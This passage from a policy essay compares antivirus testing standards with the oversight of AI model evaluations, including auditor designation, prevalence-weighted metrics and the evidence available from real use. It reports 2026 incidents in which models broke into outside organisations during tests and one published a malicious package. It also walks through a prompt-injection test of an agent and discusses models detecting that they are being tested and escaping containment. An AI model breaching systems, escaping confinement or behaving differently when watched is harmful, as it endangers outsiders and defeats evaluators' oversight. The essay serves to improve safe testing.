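| California AB 1405 | State legislature | Registration of AI auditors by 2029 | Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislature | Yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028 | The state, but no named agency approves auditors |

California will approve evaluators but will not require developers to hire them. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors who are competent and financially independent of them, but no particular agency will have approved those auditors, so a developer that chooses its own will be the first to judge whether it meets the conditions. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would combine government approval with a requirement to use the approved assessors. Very large developers would have to undergo an assessment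 every six months by IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce.

Connecticut instead offers developers an incentive, through a pilot programme that became law in May 2026. The state can approve up to five IVOs, and a developer that passes an IVO's checks can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. This may persuade developers to volunteer, but it also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient IVO.

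No voluntary rule-making organisation in AI gives both developers and evaluators a vote, as AMTSO does for security vendors and testers. Sharing an organisation helps because vendors know how their products work, testers know how vendors cheat, and each can warn the other about rules that would fail in practice. An AI organisation modelled on AMTSO could avoid NSS's first complaint by counting the two groups' votes separately and requiring a majority in both. People who neither build nor test AI models would still have no vote, though the rules are supposed to protect them.

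### How an evaluator becomes an IVO

AMTSO checks individual tests, but designation applies to the organisation that does the testing. An evaluator applies to a public agency or other designating body and shows that it is qualified. California asks for "expertise, independence, and documented methods". A bill in Ohio would make the licence voluntary and let each IVO choose which risks to assess.

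Kalkar and colleagues want designation to cover only particular kinds of work. An IVO that is good at assessing AI tutors in classrooms, for instance, should need separate approval to test a model's hacking skills. The designating body would regularly review each IVO by examining a random sample of its evaluations, along with those that had serious consequences or drew credible complaints. The IVO would get a deadline to correct small mistakes. If its evidence did not support its conclusions, it would have to repeat the analysis or do more testing at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments and could lose its designation.

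This is much stricter than AMTSO's system, which can confirm that a lab properly announced a test even if the test is poor. But a reviewer needs to know what a good evaluation looks like, and for many questions about AI nobody has a reliable method yet. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that designation should at first cover what a reviewer can already check, such as expertise and record-keeping, with requirements about methods added later. They also suggest slipping test cases with known answers into an evaluator's ordinary work, as is done in forensic laboratories. For AI, such a case might be a model deliberately trained to misbehave, to see whether the evaluator notices.

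Kalkar and colleagues argue that the designating body should not evaluate models itself, because it would have a conflict of interest. The House discussion draft of June 2026 seems to conflict with this advice, since it would give most of the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also evaluates models. Brundage and colleagues prefer a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. Such a body could probably hire experts and change its rules faster than a government agency, but it would need the protection from industry influence that NSS thought AMTSO lacked.

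### When the test itself does harm

AMTSO put public safety first in its principles because antivirus labs keep large collections of working malware. Labs must prevent samples from escaping and must not create new malware for a test, although AMTSO accepts that they sometimes have good reasons to modify existing samples. Each lab decides which malware to run and can keep it on machines it controls.

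In 2026 several tests of AI models endangered outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face is the best known. In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. Irregular, a security contractor, ran some of the tests in which models broke into outside organisations.

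The PyPI package is the clearest breach of AMTSO's principle, since it was new malware and it reached the public, although a model made it rather than a tester. Evaluators should copy the rule about preventing escape and apply it more strictly than an antivirus lab does. The lab chooses the dangerous samples for its test, whereas in a hacking test the danger is the model itself, which may find an attack that its testers did not expect. Evaluators should not copy a ban on creating malware, because they can hardly measure a model's hacking ability unless it writes attack code.

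Before the test, testers should check that the model cannot reach anything outside the test. Anthropic described its evaluations as misconfigured, which suggests that ordinary checks might have prevented at least some of the break-ins. Someone should also watch the test while it runs and have the authority to stop it.

Using a contractor makes it harder to say who is responsible. The developer and the contractor may each assume that the other has secured the network. Under AMTSO's protocol, whoever commissions a test can take on the role of tester if the lab agrees, and the lab then works as a subcontractor. An AI contract could similarly name one party that must keep the model contained, stop the test if necessary and warn anyone it harms. Confidentiality terms should never delay that warning. About three months passed before the public heard of the earliest break-in that Anthropic disclosed,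 which is a long time even if Anthropic had only recently discovered it.

The plans for IVOs barely address the danger of a model getting out. Kalkar and colleagues would have the designating body check an IVO's security and its handling of sensitive information, but mainly to keep the developer's secrets from leaking. After the events of 2026, a designating body should also check whether an IVO can contain a model.

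### AMTSO's draft on AI agents

AMTSO has begun to write rules for tests that involve AI. Its June draft, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), covers products that protect AI agents from attack. These agents are AI models that can use tools and take actions for someone, such as reading email or changing files.

Suppose a tester hides an instruction in a web page, telling an agent to send customer records to an outside address. The records are invented, and the tester controls the server at that address. The tester first runs the attack without the security product. If the agent doesn't send the records, the attack cannot show whether the product works. The tester then switches the product on and repeats the attack. If the model itself refuses to send the records, the tester notes the refusal but doesn't credit the product.

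An agent may respond differently each time, so the draft calls for repeated runs when this affects the result. Suppose the agent sends the records in 40 of 100 runs without the product and in 10 of 100 with it. A tester who credited the product with every failed attack would report a protection rate of 90%. But 60 of the attacks would have failed without the product. It prevented about 30 of the other 40, so 75% is a fairer figure. The tester's figure would also rise whenever the model got better at refusing, even if the product stayed the same.

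The draft gives a product credit for stopping an attack at any stage, as long as it prevents the harm. A product that detects a data theft only after the records are gone gets credit for detection but not prevention. Testers should also try harmless tasks that look suspicious, such as an authorised export of a large database, and report false positives separately from the attack results.

The draft turns AMTSO's first principle into practical rules. Testers should use no real customer data or passwords, keep malicious servers and documents where they cannot affect others, and avoid unnecessary risk to public systems. These rules would be sensible for tests of a model's hacking skills too, but the draft covers only security products. The international network's guidance does not cover tests of agents or how to configure the sandboxes that confine them. It refers evaluators to other documents,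 including an example protocol by METR. So neither set of guidelines covers the kind of test that went wrong in 2026.

AMTSO's rules would need more than a wider scope to cover those tests. In a test of a security product, the tester writes the attack and knows what it will do. A model in a hacking test may look for a way out of the test environment, so the containment has to withstand the same skill that the evaluator is trying to measure. Containment also makes the test less realistic, and a model that finds only a few invented websites instead of the internet may realise it is being tested. AMTSO's first principle implies that containment should take priority over realism when the two conflict. The evaluator would then have weaker evidence about the model and should report that limitation, as AMTSO's draft asks testers to do whenever their environment differs from real use.

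## Whether test results predict what happens in use

An antivirus lab can publish a fair test in full and still give buyers little idea of which product will keep their computers clean. The score measures how a product handled the lab's samples on the lab's machines. A user's results depend on which threats they encounter, how often, and whether the product is running at the time. A few studies have measured this difference for security products, but researchers have barely started to do so for AI models.

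### Why five misses can be worse than twenty

Most protection tests count every sample equally, but some threats reach millions of people and others almost nobody. The number of infections a user can expect over a period is

expected infections = *E* × Σ (*sᵢ* × *mᵢ*)

Here *E* is the number of times the user encounters a threat, *sᵢ* is the share of those encounters that involve threat *i*, and *mᵢ* is the chance that the product misses that threat. The sum runs over all threats. Weighting each miss by how often users encounter that threat is called prevalence weighting.

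Suppose a lab tests two products against 1,000 samples, and each user encounters five threats a year. Product A misses five samples, but they are widespread and account for 4% of encounters. Product B misses 20 rare samples that account for 0.4% of encounters.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples missed | 5 | 20 |
| Protection rate in the test | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Share of encounters missed | 4% | 0.4% |
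| Expected infections per 100 users a year | 20 | 2 |

Product A scores higher in the test but lets through ten times as many infections as Product B in use. A reader who took the protection rates at face value would have expected 2.5 infections with A and 10 with B.

The numbers are invented, but missing a single widespread threat can do this much damage. Microsoft's *Our protection metrics* describes Sefnit, a malware family that could use people's computers to mine bitcoin. In two months, Microsoft's removal tool found more than two million Sefnit infections on computers with up-to-date antivirus protection. In a test that counts each file once, a product that missed Sefnit might have missed only a handful of samples.

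The formula counts every infection equally, whether the program changes a browser's home page or encrypts a hospital's records. An estimate of harm would also have to weight each threat by the damage it does.

### Samples and settings

The choice of samples can change a product's score by far more than the gap between two good products. In *AI ATAC 1*, Bridges, Weber and colleagues tested eight commercial malware detectors on 100,000 files, half of them malicious, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The products that run on a user's computer caught only about half of the malware, whereas industry tests usually report more than 99%.

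Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of file tested. The researchers matched their mix to what people upload to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, so it included many files that were not ordinary programs. Several detectors were good at recognising malicious programs but missed other kinds of malicious file. But people upload files to VirusTotal because they look odd, so this mix may be no closer to what a typical user meets. The vendors also took part on condition that the researchers did not name them, so buyers can't use the results to choose a product.

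Bridges and colleagues then estimated costs, using a security team's records of how many files a computer encounters in a year. A traditional product, which recognises known malware by its signatures, was best if all malware did equal damage. Products based on machine learning were better if new malware did much more damage than old, because they caught about ten times as much new malware. The best product therefore depended on an assumption about damage, which detection tests cannot measure.

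A lab's machines also differ from many users' computers. AV-Comparatives notes that many of the malicious web addresses it collected for its early 2026 test could not infect its systems because the software on those systems was up to date. Someone who never installs updates is exposed to attacks that the test did not include.

Vendors complain about such differences when they lose points. In spring 2018 Microsoft's antivirus missed two of 5,680 malware samples in AV-TEST's test and shared 11th place out of 15 for protection. Microsoft responded in *Examining the AV-TEST March-April 2018 results* (2018) that the product encountered about 200 million samples a month, while a typical "real world" test used about 100. The 200 million matters less than it seems to, because the accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on the sample's own size. If a lab could draw 100 threats at random and a product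 stopped 98, the true rate would probably lie between 93% and 99.5%. The larger problems are that this range would include most competitors' scores and that no lab can draw threats at random from everything users meet.

Microsoft had a better argument about false positives. Its product had wrongly flagged seven harmless files, including a billing tool for midwives, but three had not appeared on any customer's machine in those two months. Microsoft also said that the test removed clues its product relied on, such as a file's original name and the website it came from. Some files were flagged in the lab but not on customers' computers. Microsoft was defending its own score with data that outsiders can't check, but a lab could test the claim about missing clues by downloading the same files in the ordinary way.

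### Fifty laptops in Montreal

Between late 2011 and early 2012, researchers in Canada observed 50 volunteers using antivirus software to find out how it performed in use, in what they called a clinical trial. They reported the trial in Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues (2013), *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections*, and analysed it again in Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018), *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*.

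The volunteers bought identical laptops at a reduced price and used them at home as they liked for four months. Each laptop had an antivirus product from Trend Micro, which helped fund the study, and software that recorded the laptop's activity. Once a month the volunteers brought in their laptops for the researchers to search for anything the product had missed. Volunteers who came to every session got back the price of the laptop and a little more.

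Trend Micro's product detected 95 different threats on 19 laptops, so 38% of the volunteers would probably have had an infection without it. It missed another 20 threats, which the researchers found on ten laptops, so it caught 95 of 115, or 83%. Two commercial labs had given Trend Micro scores of 98% and 99% for the same period.

Most of this apparent drop depends on what counts as a threat. Twelve of the 20 misses were unwanted software and seven were adware, mostly browser toolbars that the volunteers had installed without realising it. The last was a fake antivirus program that blocked other applications and demanded payment. The researchers calculated that the detection rate was 92% without the unwanted software. Without the adware as well, it would have been 99% (95 of 96), about the same as in the labs.

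The 2013 paper had classified two of the same 20 files as harmless, so the researchers' own counts differed. Months later, they rescanned the 19 files they had managed to save, and Trend Micro's product still detected none of them. The vendor may have decided that its product should not target these programs. A user whose searches keep going to the wrong website would probably disagree, but many lab scores also leave out such software.

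The comparison has other weaknesses. The two papers name different Trend Micro products, one for homes and one for businesses, so the lab scores may be for somewhat different software. The researchers' tools could also have missed well-hidden malware, in which case the real figure would be lower than 83%. One volunteer accounted for 28 of the 95 detections, so a different group of 50 people could have produced quite a different result.

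The trial was more informative about the users. Volunteers who used peer-to-peer file sharing had about 14 times the odds of a malware attack, though the sample was so small that the plausible range is 3 to 71. Those who considered themselves computer experts were also at higher risk. One possible explanation, given in the 2018 paper, is that they knew just enough to get into trouble or spent more time online. Eighteen per cent of the detected threats arrived on USB sticks or external drives, and a test that uses only web addresses would miss these.

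People whose security product had missed a threat mentioned nothing strange about the computer in about half of their reports. They also rated their protection at 7.1 out of 10, not significantly below the 7.8 that other users gave. They had learned little from using the product about how well it worked.

### What Microsoft can see

A trial with 50 people and one product cannot rank 20 products. Microsoft has far more data, because its Malicious Software Removal Tool runs every month on more than a billion Windows computers, whichever antivirus they have. The tool looks for certain widespread malware and checks whether the antivirus is switched on and up to date.

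*Measuring the health of antivirus ecosystems* (Lalonde Lévesque, Somayaji and colleagues, 2015) used a sample of these reports from June to September 2014. In any month, 11% to 12% of the computers with antivirus software were not running it with current updates. Some people had switched it off, and others had let their subscription expire. Among the computers that reported in all four months, the average infection rate was 1.33% for those with working protection throughout and 21.43% for those without it.

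Antivirus software probably does not account for the whole difference. People who let it lapse may also neglect other updates or download riskier files, and some malware switches off the antivirus after getting in. But a product can't block threats while it is off. One that stops 99% of threats when running, but is off for a tenth of them, leaves 10.9% unblocked, while one that stops 97% and is always on leaves 3%. A product that annoys people less or renews automatically could therefore protect them better than one with a higher lab score.

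The same group also tried to compare products in *Are They Real?* (Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues, 2016), which followed Windows 10 computers for four months with data from the removal tool and from Windows Defender, Microsoft's own antivirus. They found that the ranking of products changed with users' age, gender and socio-economic status. This makes sense if different groups meet different threats. Each group would then have its own values of *sᵢ* in the formula, and the best product for a student who downloads games may not be the best for a retired accountant.

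Differences in user behavior also make it hard to trust comparisons of infection rates between products. If a product is popular with people who share pirated files, its users will have more infections even if the product is excellent. Researchers can adjust for age or country, but not for habits they haven't recorded. Assigning products at random would solve this problem, as it does in medicine, and the Canadian researchers proposed this in 2009. However, their trial had only one product, and in 2018 they knew of no other published trial of this kind.

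Another limitation is that the study relied on Microsoft, which sells an antivirus product. Some of its staff worked on the study, and infections were identified with its tool, so malware that Microsoft doesn't recognise would not appear in the results. No other company had comparable data on its competitors' customers, so other researchers could hardly repeat the work without Microsoft's help.

### Prevalence weighting in a published test

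Labs can use data on real encounters without following any users. Microsoft paid AV-Comparatives for a supplementary report, *Microsoft-prevalence-based analysis of the File Detection Tests*, which the lab called a prototype. The report took the results of the lab's September 2013 and March 2014 tests and used Microsoft's data to estimate how much each missed sample mattered to customers, so the lab did not have to test anything again. A later version, AV-Comparatives' *Security data from the Microsoft Intelligent Security Graph in over 100 countries* (2016), pointed out that some malware targets particular regions or languages, so a miss can matter a great deal in one country and not at all in another.

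Weighting a test by how common each threat is would be an easy improvement, and it would change vendors' incentives when they prepare for the test. When Tencent made its scanner skip the programs in AV-TEST's speed test, users gained almost nothing. To prepare for a prevalence-weighted test, a vendor would have to work on the most common threats, which would help its customers if the weights were right.

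The weights describe the past, though, and attackers can change them. Sefnit spread through Rotbrow, a program that claimed to protect people from browser add-ons. According to Microsoft, Rotbrow had previously been legitimate software. A lab that tested products before Rotbrow began spreading Sefnit might well have counted blocking it as a false positive. Attackers also have a reason to look for whatever a popular product misses and use it more, so a rare miss may become more common.

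AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test* (2025) makes a similar point about harmless files. The lab lists how common each wrongly blocked file is, but warns that the rule that blocked a rare file could cause a major false alarm later if the vendor doesn't fix it. A clear report would therefore give both the plain count and the count weighted by prevalence. A large company has another reason to want the plain count, because malware written to attack it alone has a prevalence close to zero and may do the most damage.

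### The CrowdStrike outage

A security product can crash the computers it protects, even if it misses no threats. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to its Falcon software. Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026) reports that more than 8 million Windows computers crashed, which disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency lines. Delta Air Lines said it cancelled more than 7,000 flights and lost about $500 million.

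A detection test measures how well a product recognises attacks, and Falcon could have got a perfect score the day before the faulty update. The false positive count is the ordinary test measure closest to this kind of failure, because it measures harm a product does to its own users. But a lab can find such harm only in the version it tests, and CrowdStrike introduced this fault in an update. To judge the risk, someone would have had to examine how CrowdStrike checked updates before releasing them, and whether it sent them to a few customers first.

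CrowdStrike's shareholders, citing former employees, claimed that the company had no test plans or quality assurance team. In January 2026 a judge dismissed their lawsuit because they had not made a strong enough case that anyone intended to defraud them. He did not decide whether the testing had been adequate. A judge in Georgia had let most of Delta's separate lawsuit proceed, and it was still going on.

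AI developers can likewise change a model or its safeguards after an evaluation and send the change to every user at once, so evaluators have another reason to examine procedures as well as models.

### What insurers know

Cyber insurers have outcome data that testing labs lack, because they know which customers lost money. Coalition, an American insurer, reported in its *2024 Cyber Claims Report* that businesses with a certain Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023 as those without one, and that businesses with exposed Fortinet devices were about twice as likely.

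The Cisco figure is too large to ignore, but it doesn't prove that the firewall caused the claims. Businesses that leave such a device exposed may also have older networks or fewer security staff. Attackers may prefer common devices because one method then works on many victims. If so, a rival's device that sold as well would be just as risky. Coalition also sells security services, so it benefits when customers worry about the risks it describes. But it pays the claims, so a wrong idea of what causes them would cost it money, while a lab that gets its ranking wrong doesn't lose money so directly.

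An insurer can often tell from outside which firewall a company uses, but an antivirus program inside the network is harder to identify, so the insurer has to rely on the company's application. Claims are also rare, which makes small differences between products hard to detect. If 2% of one product's users made a claim each year and 1.5% of another's did, an insurer would need about 11,000 customers with each product to have a good chance of noticing the difference. A small vendor may not have that many customers in total, let alone with one insurer.

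So far, outcome data has supplemented lab scores more than it has replaced them. Insurers commonly ask whether an applicant has protection software on its computers and a second step at login, which concerns the type of precaution rather than a product's score. Individual buyers have even less information. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026) advises against choosing a product based on one test, or even one type of test, but the alternatives it can offer are mostly other lab tests. Vendors also still care about lab tests. Microsoft's *Transparency report* says that antivirus tests don't necessarily reflect real attacks, and on the same page advertises the company's consistently high scores.

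### Two comparisons for AI

A similar formula for AI models would need even more terms. Suppose an evaluator finds that 2% of disguised requests for dangerous help get past a model's safeguards. To estimate the harm, someone would also have to know how many people make such requests, how many of them would act on the answer, and how much the answer would improve their chances of success, none of which the evaluation measures.

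In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much AI models help beginners with laboratory work. Models had done well on written tests of laboratory biology, which raised the fear that they could guide a beginner through dangerous work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic code.

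Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain the difference. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

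The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on written tests did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that the models were harmless. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate, and the uncertainty range for individual tasks includes a considerable benefit. The results also don't cover people who already have some training. The models date from mid-2025 and are much weaker than those on sale by late 2026. Trials like this take months to run and publish, so developers will nearly always have replaced the tested models by the time the results appear.

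Software development is a comparison with more data and lower stakes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of the work on a release. Suppose it takes 36% of the work, and the rest goes into planning, checking and fixing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the number of releases rises by about 30%. The extra code may also have been less useful, or people may not have wanted more software. In any case, a test of how well a model writes code measures only one of the steps that produce the result people care about.

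Both studies found that AI did less in practice than test scores might suggest, but a test can also make a model look safer than it is. The break-ins of 2026 happened when models did things their testers had not planned for. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results are less reliable for several agents working together than for a single model, because more things can vary. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models now notice their situation so well that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they think nobody is watching. If he is right, the difference between how models behave in tests and in use will grow as they improve, and evaluators will need evidence from actual use to notice it.

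### Who holds the evidence

Several kinds of data on actual use could exist for AI, and some already do.

| Data | Who holds it | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Developers | Attempts at misuse, and honest requests the model refused | Misuse that looks like ordinary work |
| Incident reports | Developers, victims and governments | Harm that someone traced to a model | Harm that nobody noticed or reported |
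| Insurance claims | Insurers | The cost of common losses | Victims without insurance, and losses a policy excludes |
| Randomised trials | Researchers | How much a model changes what people can do | Newer models and real criminals |

Usage logs are probably the most valuable, because they record the number of attempts, which evaluators otherwise have to guess. They could also show whether a safeguard that did well in tests stops the disguised requests people actually send. But the logs contain private conversations, and each developer has only its own logs. A criminal blocked by one company can switch to another company's model, or to one that runs on his own computer and sends no logs to anyone. Microsoft could compare antivirus products because its removal tool ran on the same computers as all of them. No comparable tool monitors the use of every AI model, and many people would object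 to one, with good reason.

An outside evaluator could at least ask a developer for counts instead of conversations. The developer might report how many requests its monitoring flagged, how many of those the model answered anyway, and how many accounts it closed as a result. To check the counts, the evaluator could read a random sample of conversations under strict confidentiality, including some that the monitoring had not flagged. Without the unflagged conversations, the figures would cover only misuse that the developer already knows how to find. Microsoft's infection data has the same limitation, since it covers only infections that Microsoft knows how to detect.

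Incident reports are easier to share but harder to interpret. If a developer reports more incidents than last year, its models may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or its staff may have started looking more carefully. A rule that punished developers for reporting many incidents would encourage them to look less. Developers can make reports more useful by including how much people used the model and how the incident was discovered.

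### Why waiting for data cannot settle the worst risks

When a harm is common, people discover wrong predictions about it and can correct them. Antivirus vendors learn about missed malware within days or weeks, and most victims recover. But if tests fail to predict a catastrophe that kills thousands of people, the first clear evidence of the error is the catastrophe itself.

The absence of such events is also weak evidence. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident only that its chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. By this rule, showing that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is under one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without one. Conditions would also have to stay the same throughout, but developers release new models every few months.

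Counting each copy of a model as a separate trial adds little evidence, because the copies share the same flaws. The 8 million computers that crashed in July 2024 had probably run earlier Falcon updates many times without trouble, but this did not provide 8 million independent pieces of evidence about the next update, since they all received the same file. Thousands of copies of an AI model could likewise fail together.

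Insurers have the same problem. They can price common losses from past claims, but for an unprecedented disaster they have to rely on someone's estimate, which may come from the evaluations they want to check.

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so evaluators can count them. When a model gets out of its test environment and does little damage, evaluators learn something about containment that no written test could show them. But a fall in near misses is reassuring only if the same precautions also work against the worst cases. If developers learn to stop clumsy break-ins while models learn to hide skilful ones, the count will fall but the danger may grow.
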